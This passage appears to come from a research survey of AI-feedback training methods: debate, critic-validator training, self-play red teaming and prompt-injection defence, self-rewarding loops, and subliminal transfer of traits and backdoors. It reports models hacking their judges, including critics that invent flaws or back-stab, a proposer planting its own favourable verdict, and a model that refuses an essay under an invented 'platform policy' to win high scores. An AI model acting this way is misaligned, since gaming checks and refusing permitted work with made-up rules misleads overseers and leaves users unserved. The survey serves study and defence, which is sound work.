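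Several simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell sharply. In preliminary debates, allowing draws or using a critic that did not learn gave results no better than plain RLAIF, and sometimes worse. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

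### Different results in two other studies

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that the judge got worse under debate. They used questions from the two hardest levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, with a Qwen model as both proposer and critic and a smaller Llama model as judge. The proposer's accuracy rose during training, ending between that of a lone consultant and that of a model trained on the known answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional terms, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

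In the longer version, the critic also had the last word. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, which left the proposer little to answer, and then to attack the solution in its final statement. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab" strategy. Who has the last word seems to matter, because the extra round that helped Kenton's weakened judge was the proposer's.

A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts only 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A right solution still gets four times the reward on average, and because the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, it still favours the right ones. If the critic's attacks worked equally well on right and wrong solutions, both would get the same average reward and the proposer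 would learn nothing. That may be what happened in Kenton's runs without a word limit.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the different findings mainly to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the judges' task was also close to its limit, so Wells and colleagues had to handicap the model by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words). Kenton's problems left both the proposer and the critic more to learn. The word limit is another likely reason. The critic tried to hack the judge in both studies, but Kenton and colleagues limited how much it could write, while Wells and colleagues allowed it hundreds of words. The main results from Wells and colleagues also come from a single random seed, so the two studies are less contradictory than they look.

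Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, replaced training with selection. For each question, they had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 replies to each critique. They then simulated a better proposer by drawing several solutions at random and keeping the one that the judge scored highest. Ten draws with replacement from a pool of 50 include the top-scoring solution 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, or about 18%, of the time, compared with 2% for a single draw. They simulated a better critic in the same way, by choosing the critiques that most lowered the score. This cost about $500 per question but required no training run.

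On programming tasks, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a reply raised accuracy further. The reply also helped on ARC puzzles, but it made results worse on formal proofs in the language Lean. Letting the proposer think for the same amount of extra text did not produce the same gains on code and puzzles, but on the proofs it worked better than debate.

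Selecting stronger critiques made almost no difference on any task, so an ordinary critic seemed to do as well as an optimized one. This is hard to reconcile with Kenton's view that the critic must learn too.

| | Kenton | Wells | Arcadia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same Qwen model | mainly Qwen3.6-35B, limited to one token |
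| Tasks | competition mathematics, with much left to learn | easier competition mathematics | 28 questions on code, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Limits on the critic | 50 to 150 visible words, with private reasoning | 768 tokens per turn | no private reasoning |
| How the players improved | training | training | selection |
| Judge hacking by the critic | severe without a word limit | severe | little visible |

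The method probably explains much of the disagreement. Selection treats each question separately, so a proposer cannot gradually learn what a fixed critic overlooks, or learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others, as Kenton's unopposed model did. Arcadia's critics also had no private reasoning, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, by which time the judge had reason to doubt them. Arcadia Alignment regards the question as open, because its sample was too small to detect modest gains and its proposers may not have been under enough pressure to need a better critic.

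### Paying the critic only for real flaws

A critic would have less reason to bluff if something other than a persuadable judge checked its objections. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *RLAC*. Their critic names one likely flaw in a proposer's output, such as a false date in a biography or an input on which a program fails, and a separate validator checks it. If the flaw is real, the critic scores 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.

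An answer that must meet many requirements is correct only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. If R(c) is 1 when the answer meets requirement c and 0 when it doesn't, the answer is correct exactly when the minimum of R(c) over all requirements is 1. A perfect critic would always find a requirement with the lowest R(c), so the validator would need to check only that one.

In the biography task, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight sentences about a person. After the model was trained with the critic, 88.9% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 86.7% after training with a method that checked every claim. Training with the critic took about 77,000 checks, while the exhaustive method took about 439,000. On programming problems, training with the critic produced the highest average score of the methods tested, using about 9% of the training problems that the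 other methods used.

Wu and colleagues also tried a critic that did not learn. On code, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within a few rounds, because the proposer learned to avoid what the tests checked for. The learning critic's share stayed above 39%. On biographies, the fixed critic led to slightly more accurate text than the learning critic (82.5% of claims correct, against 81.7%), but partly because the model stated fewer facts. These results support Kenton's view that the critic has to keep learning while the proposer keeps training.

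The validator was just as important. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one, with 60.7% of claims correct instead of 61.9%. *RLAC* reduces the number of checks but still depends on the accuracy of each one, so it solves the problem of the lying critic only for flaws that a reliable validator can check.

### Training the judge as well

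An older design retrains the judge so that it can keep up with the model it judges. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) used school mathematics problems with known answers. One OpenAI model earned rewards for convincing solutions, which had to be right in its "helpful" role and wrong in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers trained a new judge, a much smaller model called the verifier, on data that included solutions from earlier rounds, with the known answers as labels.

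Over the rounds, the sneaky role needed more training to fool the verifier, and the helpful role solved more problems. Human contractors who had 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful solutions, which suggests that writing for a small model also made the reasoning clearer to people. They became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

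Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power of the model it judged. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. When the two were the same size, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky role could more easily predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that poor settings could also explain these failures. If the pattern is real, it limits how much stronger a model can be than its judge for this training to work.

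The model that wrote clearer solutions solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions people found hard to check. This trade-off is known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid it by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. The translated solutions were easier to follow and no less accurate, but nobody has yet measured the improvement in a large study with people.

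Retraining the judge this way requires known answers. For tasks where nobody knows the answer, developers would have to train the judge on similar tasks with known answers and hope its skill carries over.

### A first attempt at prover-estimator training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to block obfuscated arguments. In this format, the critic gives probabilities instead of finding the error. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models of one to eight billion parameters to debate this way on questions about long stories. Neither the proposer nor the critic learned its role reliably. The critic's probabilities stayed noisy, and in a sample debate they were close to 50% throughout. The proposer broke claims into largely unrelated parts.

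Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work at a game's equilibrium may not be learnable by ordinary training. That may be true, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. In the main run, the proposer hardly changed during training, so it never got near any equilibrium. The models were small for such long texts, the debates were shallow, and the eight-billion-parameter run lasted only 120 steps. Guan and Hou recommend making the judge's verdicts reliable and teaching the critic to give sound probabilities before the two roles compete. A trial with a capable model would be much more informative.

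### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Developers who train by debate can keep the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, regardless of the truth, and say they mostly don't mind if it lies, as long as the proposer ends up honest and correct. One of their results supports this. When they weakened the judge and told both players to mislead it, the critic kept inventing errors to the end and the judge made more mistakes, but the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

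Rewarding the critic for invented quotations could still do harm. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to help mainly by stopping training from rewarding cheating, because a model rewarded for cheating in one setting may become more willing to cheat in others. The same argument applies to the critic, which shares its weights with the proposer. Their experiments measured accuracy at mathematics, so they cannot show whether lying in one role makes the model less honest in the other. Using separate models would largely remove this worry but double the memory needed for training.

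The critic's honesty would also matter more if developers kept using the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could train models by debate and later run an occasional full debate to catch misconduct. A critic that objects to nearly everything would be of little use for this unless the judge could tell which objections were sound. Debate is also informative only if both sides are trying to win, and models that already share a hidden aim could collude instead. The researchers propose starting debate training early, before models are misaligned enough to collude, and rewarding them in a way that discourages collusion from then on.

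### Tasks without an answer key

Researchers test debate training on mathematics and code because they can check the results, but they could use the same checks to train models without debate. Debate is meant for tasks that have no answer key, such as open-ended research or writing code that other people can maintain. The most important question left open by these experiments is whether the gains carry over to such tasks.

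Experiments on mathematics may overstate how well debate works. Math problems have definite answers, and a good critic can often narrow a dispute to one false step. It is harder to settle whether a research plan is promising, so a judge may have to rely mostly on how persuasive each side sounds. Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw.

Kenton's version of the task was unusually hard in one respect, though, because the judge had to rule only on the final answer, and a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right number. A judge that accepted a valid criticism might therefore still have to work out the answer itself. A critic might help more on the many open-ended tasks where a serious flaw is enough reason to reject the work.

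*RLAC*'s biographies fall in between, because the text is open-ended but each fact can be looked up. Training worked on them, but it stopped working when the checks became random. This suggests that success depends on having a reliable check for each specific objection, even if nobody can score the whole answer. Many judgments about quality or values cannot be broken down into objections that can be checked separately.

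Evidence published since August has not settled the matter. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues described Kenton's result as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with RLAIF, and called the exploitation of judges an open challenge. They trained no models themselves, but the mixed performance of their AI judges led them to doubt training that relies on AI judges alone. Kenton's model improved under such a judge, so training with an unreliable judge can still be useful, but the outcome is harder to predict on tasks where nobody can measure accuracy during training.

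Kenton and colleagues plan to move on to such tasks, and suggest using a more capable AI judge, kept out of the training, as a stand-in for the truth. A rise in the training judge's scores alongside a fall in the stronger judge's would reveal hacking. But a trick that fools both judges would raise both scores, and researchers would mistake it for progress. People could help rule this out by examining a sample of the answers in detail, at least while they can still tell good answers from bad ones.

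## Experiments that train an attacking model against a defending one

An attacker searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and, unlike a debater, doesn't have to persuade a judge. Developers call this search red teaming, and people used to do nearly all of it by hand.

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's Gopher model wrote questions, a chatbot built on Gopher answered them, and a smaller classifier marked each answer as offensive or not. When the researchers prompted Gopher for questions to ask someone, 3.7% of half a million questions drew an offensive answer. They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the classifier scored the chatbot's answers as offensive, and the rate rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot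 what it would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive answer.

The chatbot did not change in this experiment. A developer could retrain it on the failures and search again. However, *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that a fixed attacker can't produce the new strategies needed to find further weaknesses. Much recent work therefore trains the attacker and the defender together.

### The self-play game

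In *Chasing Moving Targets*, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with each model playing both attacker and defender. They started from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless but similar in wording. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and both roles could reason privately before writing. A classifier called WildGuard then labelled whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

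The defender is rewarded separately for avoiding harm and for refusing only when it should. If each reward is worth one point, the scores are as follows.

| Request | Defender's reply | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | answers harmlessly without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | gives the harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | answers harmlessly | +1 | +1 | 2 |
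| Harmless | refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

A defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that can tell the two kinds of request apart averages 2. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's score, plus a bonus if the rewritten request is still the same kind as the original.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach an equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a harmful reply scores −1 and that any safe reply, including a refusal, scores at least 0. If some prompt led to a harmful reply, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's score at −1. The defender would then do better by refusing everything, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

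Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. The theorem also assumes an attacker that could write any prompt, and it doesn't guarantee that the defender will be useful, since a defender that always refuses is also safe.

"Safe" here means safe according to the classifier. If the classifier always misses a certain kind of harmful reply, the defender can give replies of that kind at equilibrium. Neither player has a reason to expose the mistake, because the attacker earns nothing for a success the classifier doesn't count. In a debate, by contrast, the opponent gains by pointing out what the judge has overlooked. The classifier must also judge requests correctly. Under the scoring above, a harmful reply to a request it mistakes for harmless would score −1 + 1 = 0, no worse than refusing.

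### Attack success and needless refusals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, changed several parts of this design. They trained separate models as attacker and defender. They also dropped the zero-sum reward, because under it an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a helpful answer. Their attacker had to get the defender to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. Their judge picked the better of two replies instead of scoring each one separately.

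Both groups tested their models on WildJailbreak, a dataset that includes disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look suspicious. Paulus and colleagues also retested the earlier method, using Liu's trained Qwen model and a Llama model they trained with Liu's code.

| Method and model | Disguised attacks that succeeded, before → after | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered, before → after |
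|---|---|---|
| Liu, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Liu, Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Liu, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% |
| Liu's method retested by Paulus, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 41.1% | 100% → 98.4% |
| Liu's method retested by Paulus, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 11.5% | 98.8% → 72.8% |
| Paulus, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
| Paulus, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |

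The same untrained Qwen model fails on 86.4% of these attacks in one study and 69.6% in the other, probably because the two groups used different judges to decide what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) found six ways of defining harmfulness across 76 red-teaming studies. Comparisons within a study are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

Both methods made the models considerably harder to attack. Qwen became only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but Paulus's Llama model refused about three in ten harmless requests that looked suspicious. On XSTest, another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the same model answered slightly more after training (88.0%, up from 84.4%). The effect on harmless requests therefore depends a good deal on the kind of request. It also depends on details of the training. When Liu and colleagues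 left out the private reasoning, their Llama model answered only 52.8% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests.

Attacks that adapt to the defender's replies are a harder test. One such method succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 37.2% against Liu's version, and 7.2% against Paulus's. But an attacker that planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded 66% of the time against Liu's 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%.

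Letting the attacker learn seems to help mainly against attacks similar to its own. Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training defenders on a fixed set of attacks. For the four ordinary models, self-play lowered attack success by a further 4 to 13 percentage points on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training requests. On two other sets of attacks, HarmBench and DAN, the difference was never more than 2 points either way. Paulus and colleagues found something similar for Qwen. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 16.6% after training with an attacker that didn't learn and 8.5% with one that did. On HarmBench, the figures were 5.1% and 4.7%.

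### Self-play at the scale of a commercial model

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest experiment of this kind. OpenAI trained an attacker, starting from GPT-5.5, with about as much computing power as it uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. The attacker specialized in prompt injection, planting instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys whoever planted them instead of its user.

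GPT-Red could test an attack on the defender and revise it before submitting a final version. It was allowed to change only what a real attacker might control, such as one search result, and it earned nothing for attacks that broke this rule. The defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they couldn't succeed just by stopping work. In smaller controlled experiments, defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against a fixed one, even if the fixed attacker could revise its attacks.

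*GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement, reports that the finished attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which was not part of the self-play. On one difficult class of attacks, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded.

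These are large improvements in a widely used product, but the attacker that supplied the training data also supplied most of the tests. GPT-5.6 did resist all the human-written attacks from the competition except one, which the grader had marked wrongly. It did less well on the hardest tests that OpenAI had kept out of training, which included the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and all the agentic coding tests. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, although some of the recorded failures were mislabelled. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) also concludes that leading models remain vulnerable to prompt injections that adapt to them.

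OpenAI reports that the training did not affect normal capabilities and that it tested for needless refusals, but its announcement gives no refusal figures. The company does not rely on this training alone. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, it says it used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and will continue automated red teaming while the model is in use.

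### Attackers that repeat themselves

A persistent problem is that an attacker can keep earning rewards with one trick, so the defender learns to resist only that trick. Perez's "invisible" questions were an early example. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic.

A learning defender makes this harder, because a trick stops working once the defender has learned to resist it. In Liu's self-play runs, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. But Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that attackers in self-play against only one defender often still settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the attacker faced many defenders with different weaknesses, it learned to probe each one, and attacks that beat one defender often failed against others. Later versions of the attacker also did better against nearly all versions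 of the defender, so the attacker wasn't simply forgetting old tricks as it learned new ones.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, show that an attacker's high success rate can mislead developers. They trained two existing attackers against the same small agent. One succeeded 68.75% of the time during training and the other 33.39%. They then trained one copy of the agent on each attacker's successful prompts and tested both copies against attacks not used in their training. The strongest of these attacks succeeded 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the more successful attacker's prompts and 27.5% of the time against the other copy.

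He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Both attackers' training encouraged varied text, but an attacker can produce that by rewording the same idea. PIPETTE instead rewards successful attacks that don't resemble any combination of strategies already found. Adaptive attacks on agents trained against these attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time on one benchmark, and the agents remained nearly as good at ordinary tasks. PIPETTE trains the attacker first and the defender afterwards, which suggests that variety matters more than whether the two learn at the same time.

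Using one model for both roles might make repetition worse or the attacks weaker. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks is bound to be unsafe as a defender, and that training it to be safe may make it refuse to attack. The ordinary Llama model did refuse, so their attacker was a version with its safety training removed. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) found that agents were worse than outside attackers at writing attacks on themselves. In one setup, the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.1 fell from 85.5% to 60.6% when it wrote them itself, although it refused only 3.6% of the time.

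Those agents weren't trained to attack themselves, though, whereas Liu's single model learned to do it. Paulus's better results don't settle the question either, because the two methods differ in many ways. One of Paulus's variants kept separate models and the new reward but scored replies one at a time, as Liu's judge did. For Qwen, it did much better than Liu's method on WildJailbreak (22.3% of attacks succeeded, against 41.1%) but only slightly better on HarmBench (14.9% against 16.8%). Most of Paulus's remaining improvement over Liu's method must have come from the judge that compares replies and the training algorithm used with it.

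### Learning to satisfy the classifier

A defender could also score well by learning what the classifier overlooks, which would be another case of reward hacking. Liu and colleagues reply that their gains hold up under other judges. They trained one model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and it did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard, even though WildGuard helped to score the tests. The gains against adaptive attacks also held when other AI judges scored them. This is good evidence that the defender did not merely learn one classifier's quirks, but it can't rule out mistakes that all the classifiers make.

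How the judge scores replies seems to matter more than whether the attacker learns. When Paulus and colleagues had their judge score replies separately instead of comparing them, attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8%, nearly three times the rise from freezing the attacker. They suspect that separate scores are easier to exploit. Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where a judge that compared two solutions was easier to exploit. Perhaps judges can more easily tell which of two replies is more harmful than which of two solutions is correct, but nobody has tested this directly.

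Attackers also exploit graders' errors. In one of OpenAI's tasks, a rule forbade the defender to output certain symbols, and the attacker prompted it to reply in Chinese. The automatic grader counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues say attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. This is to be expected, since the attacker is rewarded for the grader's false alarms and gets nothing for its misses. Training on false alarms could teach a defender to refuse reasonable requests. Filters can reject some invalid attacks, and *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge alongside the attacker and defender, but training a judge still requires a reliable source of correct verdicts.

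### Harmful requests and a model's own aims

A model with aims of its own could refuse a stranger's request for malware without hindering those aims, so this kind of training might leave them unchanged. None of these studies measured whether the trained defenders behave better when nobody is attacking them.

Red teaming can also uncover harmful responses to innocent requests. Only 2.3% of the questions that Gopher wrote without extra training were offensive, yet Perez and colleagues found that the chatbot sometimes gave offensive replies to innocent ones. It also repeated private training data and gave out real people's phone numbers. Developers could reward an attacker for finding ordinary situations in which an agent deceives its user. But they would need a way to recognize the deception, and the attacker would find nothing if the agent behaved well whenever a situation looked like a test.

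Resistance to attack would also help AI systems check one another, because a judge or monitor reads text written by the model it is checking, and that text can contain instructions or false claims aimed at the reader. The mathematics model that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic did something close to this when it wrote a favourable verdict into its own solution. Training against prompt injection might make judges harder to fool, although OpenAI's experiments tested agents doing tasks for users, not judges or monitors.

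## Experiments with repeated training on AI feedback

Developers can also train a model on AI judgments without giving it an opponent. The model, a copy of it or an earlier version judges the model's answers. Training then makes the approved answers more likely, and the updated model starts the next round. Mistakes in the judging can carry over from one model to the next.

In a typical round of self-rewarding, a model writes several answers to each of a few thousand prompts and then scores them itself. Each prompt's highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and training makes the higher-scoring answer more likely and the other less likely. This training often uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't require a separate reward model. The new model then writes and scores the answers for the next round.

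Random marking errors largely cancel out over thousands of prompts, but a constant bias can build up. Suppose the judge favours overconfident answers, and each round of training doubles their odds. If 10% of the answers are overconfident at first, the odds are 1 to 9. After three rounds they are 8 to 9, and 47% of the answers are overconfident. Because the judge shares its weights with the writer, training also changes the judge, which could strengthen the bias or correct it.

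### From Constitutional AI to models that reward themselves

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, replaced human ratings of harmlessness with AI judgments but kept human ratings of helpfulness. The training had two stages. In the first, an assistant trained only to be helpful replied to harmful requests, criticized each reply according to a principle from a written list (the "constitution"), and revised it. The researchers then trained the model on the revisions. In the second stage, an AI compared pairs of replies using the same kind of principles, and the researchers used its choices to train a preference model, which supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning. Paid raters preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human feedback.

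In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B through three rounds of self-rewarding, and it improved at both following instructions and judging responses. It then beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. An AI judge also scores that leaderboard, so the gains could partly reflect preferences that AI judges share.

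Later studies found that the gains tend to run out. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), self-rewarding raised a Llama 3 8B model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 34.9% in three rounds, but a fourth round added only 0.6 points. When the model also graded its own judgments and trained on those grades, it reached 39.4% in the fourth round. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), the win rate of another Llama 3 model judged by an AI fell from 21.8% in the second round to 16.9% in the third. That study reused the same prompts every round, which may have contributed. A separate problem is model collapse, in which successive models trained on AI-written text lose variety. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this can happen even if a model assesses itself perfectly.

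AI feedback is now a normal part of training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, describes human and AI feedback as still the main ways to train models on tasks whose results nobody can check directly. OpenAI reports a related practice, training GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Neither account describes a leading model trained for many rounds on its own verdicts alone, so the experiments below are more extreme than what these developers report.

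### Judges that reason before they score

In the Meta study, Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to hack. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as their standard of quality. It graded about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen judges to reproduce its grades. Some of these judges gave a grade immediately, while others were trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned in writing first. The researchers then trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps, using the small judges' grades as the reward.

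Most models trained with judges that graded immediately eventually earned the highest possible grade from their training judge, while gpt-oss-120b rated their answers lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. When the training judges reasoned before grading, both their grades and gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose. Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted this difference, because the 14-billion-parameter judge that graded immediately agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (0.88 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

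But the high ratings came from tricking the judge. Asked for a 350-word essay on which habits to change to become successful, a small Llama model trained with a reasoning judge refused, citing "platform policy". It then wrote a marker that made the response appear to be over, praised its own refusal, and invented a policy forbidding such essays. The researchers read 100 of its answers and found the same strategy throughout. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, also rated these answers highly. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the Llama model beat the baseline about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

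The reasoning judges had therefore led to a kind of hacking that the researchers' standard could not detect. The judges may have inherited gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, since reasoning judges trained without examples of that reasoning led to the ordinary kind of hacking. Longer reasoning gave better results when gpt-oss-120b did the scoring, but its scores had already proved unreliable. Only the Llama model did so well on Arena-Hard, and all the trained models were small. Occasional human checks would also be valuable, because anyone who had asked for an essay would have noticed that the model had not written it.

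### How far approval can run ahead of accuracy

Zhou gives a formula for the gap between apparent and real success. Let A be the share of a model's answers that are right, F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and M the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate is A(1 − M) + (1 − A)F, so

pass rate − A = (1 − A)F − AM ≤ 1 − A.

Suppose a model solves 20 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 19 of the 20 right answers and 72 of the 80 wrong ones. The pass rate is 91%, which is 71 percentage points above the true accuracy. The gap could not exceed 80 points, because a pass rate cannot be higher than 100%. For a model that solves 90 of the problems, the limit would be 10 points. The experiments measured how close training brings the gap to its limit.

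Zhou trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics for two rounds, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward. The instructions stopped it from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The gap between the two reached 73.5 points, close to the limit of 79.1. When the model was free to reason, it began at 83.6% accuracy and the gap reached only 8.6 points. Self-judged training is therefore riskiest on problems that a model usually gets wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge did not become more lenient.

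Changing the judge helped only in some cases. Training against a Llama judge still left a gap of about 40 points. Zhou also rewarded only answers that judges from three model families all accepted, but by the end of training, the three judges together accepted 73% of the wrong answers, up from 41%.

Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the model's worked much better. The Qwen judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when Zhou only told it to recompute the solution. In another version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the model's answer, and Zhou used the result as the training reward. This judge accepted none of the roughly 380 wrong answers it was tested on, but the trained model did not become more accurate.

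This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problems. Zhou's judge solved 93% of them because it was allowed to reason, while the model it supervised was not. In a similar test on code, the weakest judge did worse when it had to commit to an answer before judging. The method therefore does little to help supervise a more capable model, and it requires answers that a program can compare exactly.

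### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A teacher model can also influence a student through data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a teacher model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. The student starts from the same base model and never sees the instruction about owls, but it often says "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

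*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. A student with the same starting weights can learn this pattern by acquiring the preference that caused it. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would not correspond to the same preference. Shuffling the numbers destroys the effect.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. They found no effect when they trained all the weights. The effect also weakened when the model's standing instructions differed between training and testing. In one case, a student model's answers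 mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time with the instructions used in training and 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

Feng and colleagues agree that LoRA strengthens the effect but disagree that it is the only cause. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. The effect also grew with more data and with penalties that kept the student close to its original weights. Training all the weights took far more data than LoRA to produce the effect, so a small experiment that finds no effect does not guarantee safety at a larger scale.

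*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, passed between models in the same way as the harmless love of cats. The main condition for this transfer is that the teacher and student descend from the same model, which is usually true in self-improvement loops. If the teacher has a bad trait, filtering out visibly bad examples may therefore not be enough to keep the student from acquiring it.

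A teacher model's bias can pass to a student that isn't trained on any text the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) used two copies of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, with no special instructions, wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. The other, told that it loved a particular animal, judged the lists. Training the first copy on the judge's preferences made it favor that animal more, and reversing the preferences made it favor the animal less. In some cases a second round strengthened the effect. However, the researchers subtracted a neutral judge's scores to isolate the bias, which developers would not normally do when using an AI judge.

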